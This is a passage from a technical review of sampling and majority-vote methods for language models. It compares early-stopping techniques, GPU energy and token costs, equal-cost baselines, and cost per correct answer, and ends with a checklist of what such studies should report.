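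Accuracy hardly changed. Across 3,600 model-problem pairs, Funnel of Thoughts and the full 32-sample vote were both right or both wrong on 3,580. Of the other 20, Funnel of Thoughts was right on 12 and the full vote on eight.

The hesitation markers may matter less than the paper suggests. When finished answers were saved, deleting samples at random gave 94.38% accuracy and using the markers to choose them gave 94.47%, a difference of about three problems in 3,600. The full vote scored 94.36%. Without saving finished answers, random deletion scored 93.94% and the markers 94.61%. Most of these problems are easy, though, and the markers might help more on hard ones. The method lowered accuracy slightly when it started from eight samples, made no difference at around 16, and helped slightly from 24 upwards.

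Tu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeepPrune*, predict which samples will reach the same answer so that most can be stopped early. In most of the models they studied, more than 80% of pairs of samples for a question ended with the same answer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict, from the beginnings of two samples, whether their answers would match. They then grouped the samples by these predictions and let at most 20 from the largest group finish. This used 65.7% to 88.5% fewer tokens than a vote among 512 samples, with accuracy within about three points.

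Much of that saving comes from comparing against 512 samples, far more than most votes need. The judging model also uses GPU time. Deleting similar samples can be risky on hard problems, where correct solutions may resemble each other and still add useful votes. When Park and colleagues tested Slim-SC, another method that deletes similar samples, average accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 69.4% to 61.7%.

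### One method, several savings

The saving from Funnel of Thoughts depends on what one counts. The table shows the results for all the stored samples, which cover four sets of mathematics problems, separately from those for a live run of a 7-billion-parameter model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME.

| What the method saves | All four problem sets | Live run on the 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Attention operations | 48.7% | 56.1% |
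| All operations of the model | 28.8% | – |
| Generated tokens | 23.0% | 33.9% |
| Total running time | – | 37.6% |

Attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so its work grows with the square of the sample's length. Cutting a 30,000-token sample at 14,000 tokens removes 53% of its tokens but 78% of its attention operations. The model's other operations take the same amount of work for every token, so the saving across all operations is smaller than 78%. The paper's often-repeated figures of 56.1% and 28.8% also come from different problems. On the two harder sets, the saving across all operations was 44.0%.

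In the live run, the time for 30 problems fell 37.6%, from 21,561 to 13,445 seconds, or from about twelve minutes to seven and a half per problem. This saving is much closer to the saving in tokens than to the saving in attention operations, as one would expect when memory rather than arithmetic limits the speed. Deleting samples also frees memory, so waiting samples can start sooner.

Park and colleagues didn't measure energy. If the GPU's power draw stayed roughly constant, its energy use would also fall by about 38%, but power draw could change as the batch shrinks.

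On the easier problems, Adaptive-Consistency, which stops drawing samples early, saved 65.6% of attention operations and Funnel of Thoughts saved 41.7%. On the harder ones, where votes take longer to settle, Adaptive-Consistency saved 44.9% and Funnel of Thoughts 57.3%. Across the problem sets, a newer stopping method, Difficulty-Adaptive Self-Consistency, saved 69.4% of all operations and Funnel of Thoughts saved 28.8%, with the same accuracy. Combining these two methods saved 80.9% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points.

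By that measure, drawing fewer samples seems better than cutting them short. But the researchers calculated the savings of the stopping methods by going through stored samples in order, as though the model had generated them one at a time. Running samples together instead of one after another changes the time and energy used, but not the total number of operations.

### Weighing the next sample against its energy

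Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026), in *ATEST*, take energy into account when deciding whether to keep sampling. Their program answers questions on a GPU that other jobs may be using, with a fixed energy budget for the whole set. It draws one sample, then decides at each step whether to go on to three, four, six and finally eight.

At each step it estimates two things. The first is how likely the leading answer is to remain the leader if sampling went all the way to eight, which the program finds by simulating the missing votes many times. From this it calculates the gain ΔU, the increase in that likelihood that the next step would bring. The second estimate is the energy E of the next step. The program predicts it from the number of new samples and the current state of the GPU, adds a safety margin, and corrects its predictions after every step by comparing them with the measured energy. It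 continues only if

ΔU / E ≥ γ and E ≤ the energy left in the budget

where γ is the smallest gain per joule that the operator accepts.

The paper illustrates the rule with a mathematics question. If the first three answers are all 42, another sample would hardly change anything, so the program stops whether the GPU is idle or busy. If they are 42, 42 and 40, the outcome is less certain. In a simple simulation where each of the five remaining votes is 42 with a probability of two-thirds and 40 otherwise, 42 wins outright 79% of the time and ties 16% of the time. On an idle GPU the next step uses little energy, so the program draws a fourth sample. On a busy GPU the same step uses several times as much energy, so the gain per joule can fall below γ, in which case the program returns 42.

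That fourth sample can at most tie 40 with 42. If the program breaks ties by keeping the answer that appeared first, as the same researchers did in their study of generation schedules, the result wouldn't change. The fourth sample would then matter only because it could lead to the fifth and sixth.

In the tests, the energy measured for a query of four samples was up to 4.1 times as high when other jobs were running. That maximum was on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. On the word problems of GSM8K, the energy rose from 121.7 to 455.6 joules, a factor of 3.7. These figures include the energy that the other jobs used while the samples were running. On GSM8K, the GPU's average power rose from 77 to 431 watts, more than enough to explain the increase.

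This way of counting makes sense if a job is responsible for the whole GPU while it runs. If the other jobs would have run anyway, it overstates the extra electricity used by the samples. A rule based on it may therefore stop sampling early when that saves little electricity.

Each method ran the small model Phi-3-mini on an A100 and received 500 questions per dataset as the load rose from idle to high. On GSM8K, ATEST averaged 2.09 samples per question on the idle GPU and 1.00 under high load. It answered every question, 62.6% of them correctly. Always taking four samples gave only 36.4% accuracy, mostly because the budget was too small for four samples on 51.8% of the questions, which were refused.

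A second version of ATEST measures accuracy and energy in advance, then chooses the number of samples for each question before drawing any. Including that preparation, it used 48 times as much energy as the step-by-step version. The preparation took 7.16 megajoules, while answering the 2,000 test questions took 0.156 megajoules, almost the same as the step-by-step version's 0.153. The ratio therefore depends almost entirely on how many questions follow the preparation. At the same energy per question, it would fall to about 2 after 92,000 questions and to 1.1 after a million, if the model, GPU and type of question stayed the same.

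With no other jobs on the GPU, a fixed batch of four used 6% to 27% less energy per correct answer than the step-by-step version on all four datasets, although it still left some questions unanswered to stay within the budget. Checking between steps also made the slowest answers slower. On GSM8K, 95% of the step-by-step version's answers arrived within 1.08 seconds, compared with 0.51 seconds for the version that chose in advance and drew its samples in one batch.

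### When three samples use more energy than eight

We can use the averages from Kashaniyan and Jannesari's study of generation schedules to calculate when stopping early saves energy on an otherwise idle GPU. The calculation counts each sample drawn on its own as 631 joules for Phi-3 and 596 joules for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Schedule | Phi-3 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples, one after another | 1,262 J | 1,192 J |
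| Three samples, one after another | 1,893 J | 1,788 J |
| Four samples, one after another | 2,524 J | 2,384 J |
| Eight samples in one batch | 1,286 J | 975 J |

Stopping after three samples drawn one at a time uses 47% more energy than a batch of eight for Phi-3 and 83% more for Qwen. The batch uses as much energy as 1,286 / 631 = 2.0 single samples for Phi-3 and 975 / 596 = 1.6 for Qwen. A rule that draws samples one at a time must therefore stop after about two on average to save any energy, but Adaptive-Consistency at its default threshold never stops before four.

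The other units give different results for the same decision. This table compares three samples drawn singly with eight in a batch, assuming that the samples are equally long:

| Unit | Phi-3 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 62.5% fewer | 62.5% fewer |
| Price of the output, charged by the token | 62.5% lower | 62.5% lower |
| Average waiting time | 70% longer | 107% longer |
| GPU energy | 47% more | 83% more |

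The user of a paid interface saves more than half of the output charge by stopping, whatever happens to the provider's electricity use.

The break-even point is approximate. Questions on which the vote settles quickly are probably easier and have shorter answers, so their samples may use less energy than average. Subtracting the GPU's idle power, as in the earlier recalculation, raises Qwen's break-even point from 1.6 to about 2.0 samples. The models are also small, and longer answers gain less from batching, which would raise the break-even point further. If eight long samples use four times the energy of one, stopping after three saves a quarter of the energy.

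### Small batches and busy servers

Drawing samples in small batches keeps part of both savings. A user could draw four samples together, stop if they agree, and otherwise draw four more. For Phi-3, a batch of four uses 974 joules, so this uses less energy than a batch of eight only if fewer than 32% of the questions need the second batch. For Qwen, a batch of four uses 802 joules, and the limit is 22%.

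Whether starting with two samples saves energy depends on the model. Suppose the software draws two samples, stops if they agree, and otherwise draws six more in one batch. In the accuracy part of the same study, the first two samples disagreed on 25% of the questions for Phi-3 and on 63% for Qwen. A pair uses 795 joules for Phi-3. Even if the batch of six used as much energy as a batch of eight (1,286 joules), the average would be 795 + 0.25 × 1,286 = 1,117 joules, 13% less than always drawing eight. For Qwen, a pair uses 670 joules. Even if the batch of six used only as much as a batch of four (802 joules), the average would be 670 + 0.63 × 802 = 1,175 joules, 21% more than always drawing eight.

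Two matching answers are weaker evidence than eight votes, so Phi-3's saving might also come with lower accuracy. The online version of PETS similarly draws four samples and then the rest of its allowance, so it can run as two batches, while the offline version and Blend-ASC choose a new question after every sample.

On a busy server, by contrast, stopping early can save energy even if the user draws samples one at a time, because continuous batching runs each sample alongside other people's requests. At the server's limit in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, a 500-token sample used about 460 joules. At that rate, three samples use about 1,380 joules and eight use about 3,680, so stopping after three saves 62.5% of the energy, the same share as for tokens.

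Stopping early saves far less energy at moderate traffic, where an extra sample used about 46 joules, so leaving out five saves 230 joules instead of 2,300. The schedule study didn't test continuous batching, so these figures combine results from different models and machines. The user still waits for the samples one after another unless the software draws them in groups.

A large offline job can stop early and still batch efficiently, because it can fill its batches with different questions. With 10,000 questions, the software can draw two samples for each, check the votes, and then draw more only for the undecided questions. Each batch stays full until the last few questions, and no one is waiting for any particular answer. A single user with one question on a private GPU has no other questions to batch, so generating all eight samples at once will often use less energy than stopping after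 three.

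## Comparing models and methods at equal cost

With the same computation, a user could sample a model eight times per question, have it criticise and rewrite its own answer, have several copies debate, or ask a larger model once. To find out which option is best, a researcher has to give each one the same budget and decide whether to measure it in tokens, seconds or joules.

### Plain sampling as the baseline

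Most methods for improving a model's answers make it write more text, and more text raises accuracy by itself. If a debate among three copies of a model takes nine calls and beats a single answer, the gain may come from the debate or just from the extra calls.

The equal-cost rule separates these explanations by comparing a method with what plain repeated sampling achieves on the same budget. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, applies it in three steps:

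1. Count all the tokens that the method generates per question, including critiques, messages between copies and checks.
2. Draw many samples from the same model on the same questions, and plot the accuracy of a majority vote against the tokens used as N grows.
3. Find the vote's accuracy at the method's token count and subtract it from the method's accuracy.

The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 74.0% of a set of GSM8K word problems correctly after a debate, compared with 70.1% for a single sample. The debate generated 2,539 tokens per question, about 8.5 times as many as the 297 in a single sample. A vote among that many samples was right 79.2% of the time. The debate was therefore 3.9 points more accurate than one sample but 5.2 points less accurate than a vote using the same number of tokens.

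The number of samples must be whole, so Mirzaei estimates the result for 8.5 samples by interpolating linearly between the two nearest measured points, here the votes of 8 and 12. The curve flattens as N grows, so this slightly underestimates the baseline and favours the methods under test.

### Seven methods against more samples

Mirzaei compared seven methods with this baseline, using Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from the harder MATH-500. The smallest model's results on GSM8K show the typical pattern:

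| Method | Accuracy | Generated tokens | Vote with the same tokens | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer with reasoning | 72.0% | 292 | 70.1% | +1.9 |
| Plan-and-Solve (write a plan, then solve) | 70.0% | 319 | 70.1% | −0.1 |
| Self-Refine (three rounds of criticism and rewriting) | 72.0% | 1,784 | 78.3% | −6.3 |
| Reflexion (retry if the model thinks it was wrong) | 74.0% | 323 | 70.1% | +3.9 |
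| Reflexion, forced to retry three times | 71.3% | 1,197 | 76.3% | −5.0 |
| Best-of-eight, chosen by the same model | 71.3% | 2,369 | 79.1% | −7.7 |
| Debate among three copies | 74.0% | 2,539 | 79.2% | −5.2 |

All seven methods were tested on the two smaller models and four of them on the largest, which makes 36 comparisons with plain sampling across both benchmarks. After a statistical correction for testing several methods at once, since one of seven may look good by luck, no method was reliably better than plain sampling, ten results were reliably worse, and 26 were too close to call. In all ten worse results, the model had judged or rewritten its own work. Only two of the ten remained reliably worse when Mirzaei applied the correction across all 36 comparisons.

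Reflexion's good score in the table doesn't show that reflection helps. The smallest model labeled its first answer correct on every question, so it never retried and gave only one answer per question. Forcing it to retry lowered the score. A study of any method that does extra work only in some cases therefore has to report how often it did so.

The best-of-eight result can be checked without matching budgets by taking a majority vote over the same eight samples instead of having the model judge them. Voting was better by 5 to 17 points for the two smaller models. For the 7-billion-parameter model it was better by only 2.0 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500, differences that could be chance. The larger model judged better mostly because it agreed with the majority more often. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's choice differed from the vote on 30 of 150 questions, and the 7-billion-parameter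 model's choice differed on 8. When only the vote or the model's choice was right, it was usually the vote.

A better judge could improve on the majority vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports on three models that each answered 150 questions 16 times. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer was among the 16 in 87.7%. A perfect judge could therefore add 9.3 percentage points without drawing another sample. When the vote was wrong, however, the correct answer was missing from the samples more than half the time, so no way of choosing among them could have helped.

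With 150 questions, Mirzaei's test can typically detect differences of five or six points, so some of the 26 close results may be modest gains or losses. The models are small, and larger ones may judge their own work better. Essays and summaries have no majority answer to count, and criticism may be more useful there.

The results also depend on how a study scores unfinished answers. Mirzaei cut answers off at 1,024 tokens and counted those without a final result as wrong. With the largest model on MATH-500, best-of-eight was 2.4 points below the baseline on all 150 questions. On the 109 questions that every method finished, it was 2.7 points above, a statistically significant difference. Those 109 are the easier questions, so neither figure is clearly right.

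### What a pool of samples can and can't show

Testing votes of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16 samples separately would take 52 samples per question. Mirzaei generated 16 and reused them for every vote size. To estimate the accuracy of a four-sample vote, the software picks four of the 16 at random, takes the vote, adds up the four token counts and repeats this 200 times. Because the samples are independent, any four of them can stand in for four new ones. The average accuracy and average token count give one point on the curve of accuracy against tokens.

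The estimates are noisier for large N. There are 1,820 ways to pick four samples from 16 but only one way to pick all 16, so the estimate at N = 16 uses a single vote per question.

This works because four samples have the same total number of tokens whether the model generates them alone or among 16. Time and energy don't add up this way. Kashaniyan and Jannesari measured 631 joules for a single Phi-3-mini sample, but 161 joules per sample in a batch of eight. Dividing the energy of a large batch among its samples would therefore make small votes appear to use far less energy than they do.

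A batch of four samples needs as many decode steps as its longest sample has tokens, so a researcher can work out the number of steps for any four samples in the pool. To convert steps into seconds, the researcher also has to measure how long a step takes at each batch size. Kashaniyan and Jannesari therefore used a pool of eight samples only for accuracy, and ran each batch size separately to measure time and energy.

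Methods with equal token counts can also differ greatly in energy. Self-Refine generated 1,784 tokens per question in up to seven successive calls. Kashaniyan and Jannesari measured 2.22 joules per token for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model when it generated one sequence at a time on an A100. At that rate, Self-Refine would use about 4,000 joules and take about 35 seconds. Six samples contain about as many tokens, but in a single batch they would use between 800 and 975 joules and take less than eight seconds. At equal energy, Self-Refine would have to be compared with about four batches of eight samples.

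That estimate applies to a user with one question and an otherwise idle GPU. With thousands of questions, the software could batch critiques of different questions, and energy use would follow the number of tokens more closely. Mirzaei counted only generated tokens, partly because sequential methods look best by that measure. Counting input tokens also favours plain sampling, since best-of-eight has to reread eight solutions. When Mirzaei included them, best-of-eight's largest deficit grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points.

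### Cost per correct answer

Comparing methods at a fixed budget shows which is more accurate, but not whether the extra accuracy is worth its price. To judge that, a researcher can calculate the cost of each correct answer. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) does this first for a single problem. If one attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R, a correct answer takes 1/R independent attempts on average, so its expected cost is C/R. If the model can never solve the problem, the cost is infinite.

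The same idea gives two measures for a whole benchmark. Let c_N be the average cost of a question when the model draws N samples, and a_N the accuracy of the combined answer. Then

average cost per correct answer = c_N / a_N

incremental cost per correct answer = (c_N − c_M) / (a_N − a_M)

The incremental cost is the price of each *additional* correct answer when the user goes from M samples to N.

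Researchers should calculate a benchmark's cost per correct answer by dividing the total cost by the total number of correct answers, because averaging the costs per correct answer of individual problems gives a different result. Suppose each attempt costs one cent and a model has a 90% chance of solving one problem and a 10% chance of solving another. The cost per correct answer is about 1.1 cents on the first problem and 10 cents on the second, an average of about 5.6 cents. But one attempt at each problem costs two cents in total and produces one correct answer on average, so the benchmark's cost per correct answer is two cents.

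Kashaniyan and Jannesari's GSM8K figures show how the two measures behave:

| Samples | Phi-3: accuracy | Phi-3: energy per question | Phi-3: energy per correct answer | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: energy per question | Qwen: energy per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.4% | 631 J | 775 J | 51.4% | 596 J | 1,160 J |
| 2 | 81.4% | 795 J | 977 J | 51.4% | 670 J | 1,304 J |
| 4 | 86.8% | 974 J | 1,122 J | 61.2% | 802 J | 1,310 J |
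| 8 | 89.8% | 1,286 J | 1,432 J | 69.8% | 975 J | 1,397 J |

For Phi-3, the average energy per correct answer nearly doubles, from about 775 joules with one sample to 1,430 joules with eight. The seven extra samples add 655 joules per question and raise accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, so each additional correct answer takes 655 / 0.084, or about 7,800 joules. That is ten times the single-sample average. For Qwen, the seven extra samples add 379 joules per question and raise accuracy by 18.4 points, so each additional correct answer takes about 2,060 joules.

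The energy used per additional correct answer also shows when to stop sampling. For Phi-3, it rises from about 6,400 joules when going from one sample to four to 10,400 when going from four to eight. For Qwen, it is about 2,000 joules at both steps, so there is no sign of diminishing returns up to eight samples.

A user who looked only at average cost would never draw a second sample from either model. The average falls only if accuracy grows by a larger factor than energy use. Eight Qwen samples use 1.64 times the energy of one, so the vote would have needed 84% accuracy to break even. Phi-3 could not break even, because its accuracy would have to double from 81.4%. The average cost also counts a wrong answer only as wasted energy. If an error could mislead a doctor or break a program, the incremental cost is more useful, because the user can compare it with the harm that an extra correct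 answer avoids.

These figures are approximate. The accuracy comes from 500 questions, and the energy from new samples on 100 of them. The 95% confidence interval for Phi-3's gain in accuracy runs from 5.8 to 11.2 points. That uncertainty alone puts the incremental energy between about 5,800 and 11,300 joules. The two models also ran on different GPUs, so the halves of the table can't be compared.

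The unit matters as much as the measure. This is how the average cost per correct answer changes between one sample and eight, with tokens calculated from the average answer lengths:

| Cost per correct answer | Phi-3 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 308 → 2,236 (7.3 times) | 525 → 3,095 (5.9 times) |
| GPU time | 6.2 → 9.9 s (1.6 times) | 10.2 → 10.9 s (1.1 times) |
| GPU energy | 775 → 1,432 J (1.8 times) | 1,160 → 1,397 J (1.2 times) |

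The cost of a correct answer from Qwen would rise sixfold for a user who pays by the token, while the energy bill per correct answer would rise by a fifth for a user with a private GPU.

### Accuracy per watt

Another measure divides accuracy by power instead of energy. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, propose it for comparing models that are small enough to run on a personal computer. They tested more than 20 such models on eight kinds of chip with a million questions, and define

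accuracy per watt = average accuracy / average power

accuracy per joule = average accuracy / average energy per question

Accuracy per joule is the inverse of the average energy per correct answer. Accuracy per watt leaves out how long the answer takes. Between 2023 and 2025, the best combination of model and chip improved 5.3-fold in accuracy per watt but 18-fold in accuracy per joule, because newer chips also finish sooner.

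Accuracy per watt can be misleading for repeated sampling because it leaves out running time. When Qwen went from one sample to eight, its average power rose only from 113 to 128 watts, so accuracy per watt improved by about 20%, but accuracy per joule fell by 17%. Generating Phi-3's eight samples one by one gives the same accuracy as generating them in a single batch and uses 4.6 times the energy, yet its accuracy per watt is 27% higher because it draws less power (140 watts against 178).

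Saad-Falcon and colleagues report both per-watt and per-joule figures. They ran one question at a time, which suits a laptop with one user. The per-watt figures are useful when power supply is the limit, as it may be in a laptop or a data centre with a fixed grid connection. Researchers need the per-joule figures to compare different numbers of samples.

### A small model sampled often or a larger one asked once

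The equal-cost rule applies to models as well as methods. If a user can run a larger model, one alternative to sampling a smaller model many times is to sample the larger one once.

Kashaniyan and Jannesari's data allow one such comparison on the same type of GPU. On an A100, Phi-3 used about 786 joules per sample when it generated samples one by one, and Qwen used 975 joules for eight samples in a single batch. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, was right 81.4% of the time with one sample, while Qwen, with 1.5 billion, was right 69.8% of the time with eight. The larger model was more accurate and used about a fifth less energy. Switching from a single Qwen sample to Phi-3 takes about 630 joules per additional correct answer, less than a third of the figure for taking seven more Qwen samples.

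Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2025), in *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies*, reached a similar result with Llama models. They compared a 1-billion-parameter model, asked once or with a vote over up to 16 samples, with an 8-billion-parameter model asked once. They used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which they divided into eight subject areas. Averaged over those areas, the vote raised accuracy by about two points and energy use by 117%, while the larger model raised accuracy by 28 points and energy use by 46%.

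Two choices in the set-up favoured the larger model. First, Wilhelm and colleagues allowed only one token per answer, the letter of the chosen option. A single run at temperature 0 returns the model's most probable letter, which is also what a majority vote over many samples returns, so extra samples could add almost nothing. Second, they ran one question at a time on an Nvidia L40S. A model with eight times the parameters would normally need far more than 46% extra energy, so the GPU was probably idle much of the time and its fixed power use hid most of the difference. On a busy server, the larger model would probably need a larger percentage of extra energy.

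Letting the small model reason for up to 512 tokens before answering raised its accuracy on mathematics from 11% to 31%, but used about 150 times as much energy as one-token answers. The larger model reached 39% without reasoning and used only 37% more energy than the small model's one-token answers. The factor of 150 comes from comparing hundreds of decode steps with one, with no other sequences in the batch to share each step's energy.

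Jin and colleagues added a third option, a model trained to reason at length. They compared ordinary Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, the same models with a vote of five samples, and versions that had learned long reasoning from the larger model DeepSeek-R1. Voting used 2.0 to 4.7 times the energy of a single answer and improved accuracy little.

The reasoning versions gained far more on mathematics. On MATH-500, the smallest one solved 83.2% of the problems with 135 watt-hours, while the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model, more than twenty times its size, solved 45.7% with 425 watt-hours. The small reasoning model used just over a sixth as much energy per correct answer.

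On other tasks, reasoning was a less energy-efficient way to raise accuracy. For programming, moving from the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model to the ordinary 7-billion one raised accuracy by 16.8 points and reduced energy per question by 40%. Adding reasoning to the smallest model raised accuracy by a similar 17.3 points but increased energy by 57%. On common-sense questions, the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model beat the reasoning versions of both the 1.5-billion and 7-billion models. In the most extreme case, a reasoning model used 97 times the energy of its ordinary version on a set of programming problems.

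Several features of this experiment made voting look poor. Repeating prefill for every sample raised voting's energy use, especially on the common-sense tasks, where answers were one token long. The ordinary models were also weak for their size. The 32-billion-parameter one scored 45.7% on MATH-500, about the same as the 44.1% that Mirzaei's 1.5-billion-parameter model scored with a single sample on 150 of the same problems. Jin and colleagues say their ordinary models lacked the later training that the reasoning versions received, while Mirzaei used versions trained to follow instructions.

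They argue that voting gives weak results because a majority vote lowers accuracy when a model is right less than half the time. That holds for questions with two possible answers, but on MATH-500 the accuracy of Mirzaei's smallest model rose from 44.1% with one sample to 55.8% with 16.

A majority vote across different models can be less accurate than the best of them alone, because weaker models can outvote a stronger one when they agree on a mistake. *From Small to Large* (2026) took a majority vote across twelve models on medical questions. The vote was right 88.0% of the time and the best single model 88.3%, although the vote cost as much as all twelve models combined. The best committee of any size, chosen after the results were known, reached 89.4%. A vote across six smaller models scored 85.1%, while the best of the six scored 86.8% alone.

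A user choosing between models can therefore plot each one's accuracy against cost and pick the most accurate at their budget. Sampling a small model many times is better only where its curve is above the point for a single sample from the larger model, which did not happen with ordinary voting in any of these experiments. The small model could still be the better choice if the larger one doesn't fit on the user's GPU, or if the small one has been trained much better for the task.

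### Different numbers of samples for different models

Researchers sometimes draw fewer samples from the models that are most expensive to run. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions, with 20 samples per question from 31 models, five each from DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-4-Scout, and three from DeepSeek-R1. A separate test of voting with eight models again used five samples from DeepSeek-V3.2 and three from DeepSeek-R1.

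Two equally good models can look different if one is sampled more times than the other. Suppose each model is right 60% of the time on a question with two possible answers. A majority vote of three samples from one model is right 64.8% of the time, while a vote of 20 samples from the other is right 81.4% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties.

Wind and colleagues also used the samples to measure how confident a model was. Their score is

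confidence = 1 − (entropy of the answers) / log(number of options + 1)

Entropy is 0 when all samples agree and grows as their answers vary more. The extra option is for samples with no valid answer. The team called a wrong answer dangerously overconfident if it was clinically risky and its confidence was at least 0.80.

The number of samples that must agree to reach that threshold depends on N. With four options, three or five samples must be unanimous, because a two-to-one split gives a confidence of only 0.60 and a four-to-one split gives 0.69. With 20 samples, one answer can differ from the rest (0.88), but two cannot.

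Suppose a model picks the same risky wrong option in 80% of its samples. It passes the threshold 51% of the time with three samples, 33% with five and 7% with 20. A model sampled three times could therefore seem seven times as overconfident as an identical model sampled 20 times. The effect in the study was probably much smaller, because most models chose the same option in nearly all their samples on most questions. Mean confidence was above 90% even without supporting documents in the prompt.

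Giving every model 20 samples wouldn't have made their token use equal either. In the voting test, ordinary models could write at most 10 tokens per answer and reasoning models up to 4,096. Twenty answers from an ordinary model are therefore at most 200 tokens, while three from a reasoning model can exceed 12,000. A study can handle both problems by reporting two comparisons. One uses the same N for all models, which here would mean picking three of the 20 stored samples at random, as Mirzaei did with the pool of 16. The other gives each model the same budget and lets N vary.

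### More questions or more repeats

A researcher with a fixed number of samples must also decide how to divide them between questions and repeats. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) analyses this choice for yes-or-no questions. If a model answers yes with probability p, its self-consistency error is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is the chance that a new sample disagrees with the model's usual answer. The researcher draws n samples for each of m questions, estimates the error on each question from the share of yes answers, and averages the results.

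With few repeats, this estimate is too low. If p is exactly one half, the true error is 50%. But a single sample always agrees with itself, so the estimate is zero, and two samples give 25% on average. Adding more questions doesn't correct this, because the estimate is too low on each of them. Nowak proves that the expected squared error of the overall estimate is at most

1/(8m) + 1/(πn) + 1/(2mn)

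The term with only m comes from having a limited set of questions, and the term with only n comes mainly from the underestimate. For a budget of B = m × n samples, the bound is smallest when

m = √(πB/8) and n = √(8B/π)

so both grow with the square root of the budget. With 1,000 samples, that is about 20 questions with 50 repeats each. With 10,000, it is about 63 questions with 160 repeats.

This rule is for measuring how consistent a model is, and would be a poor choice for measuring how often it is right. A researcher can estimate single-sample accuracy without repeats, and sampling a new question gives more information than resampling an old one. Suppose average accuracy is 60% and the correlation between samples of the same question, ρ, is 0.9. The standard error of the measured accuracy is then 1.5 points with 1,000 questions asked once each, and 10.4 points with 20 questions asked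 50 times each.

Measuring the accuracy of a vote lies between these cases. An eight-sample vote needs at least eight samples per question, so 1,000 samples cover at most 125 questions. Beyond the largest N under study, further samples are more useful on new questions. Halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many questions, so Mirzaei would have needed roughly 600 questions per benchmark to detect differences of about three points instead of six.

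### What to report

Of the six earlier studies that Kashaniyan and Jannesari reviewed, only two named the hardware. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) plans a more complete comparison but has no results yet. It will compare one long attempt with several short ones that use the same total number of reasoning tokens, and record accuracy, time and energy separately. Failed runs will count towards the cost.

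A reader can check a comparison of sampling methods, and repeat it, if the report includes:

- the model and version, number format, temperature, reasoning setting and length limit
- N for every model, how the software combined the answers, and how it broke ties
- the generation schedule, and whether the server was handling other requests
- prompt tokens and generated tokens as separate figures, with hidden reasoning included and the tokeniser named
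- the time from question to combined answer, as an average and a P95, with the scoring or reading step included
- the energy per question, the type and number of GPUs, the measurement boundary, and whether the figure includes idle power
- accuracy with a confidence interval and the number of questions, preferably the same questions used to measure time and energy
- the accuracy of plain sampling from the same model at several values of N, so that readers can compare any other method at equal cost
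- both the average and the incremental cost per correct answer, each with its unit
- the share of answers that reached the length limit or had no usable result, with their cost included
- for adaptive methods, how many samples each question received, how often the extra steps ran, and the cost of any preparation
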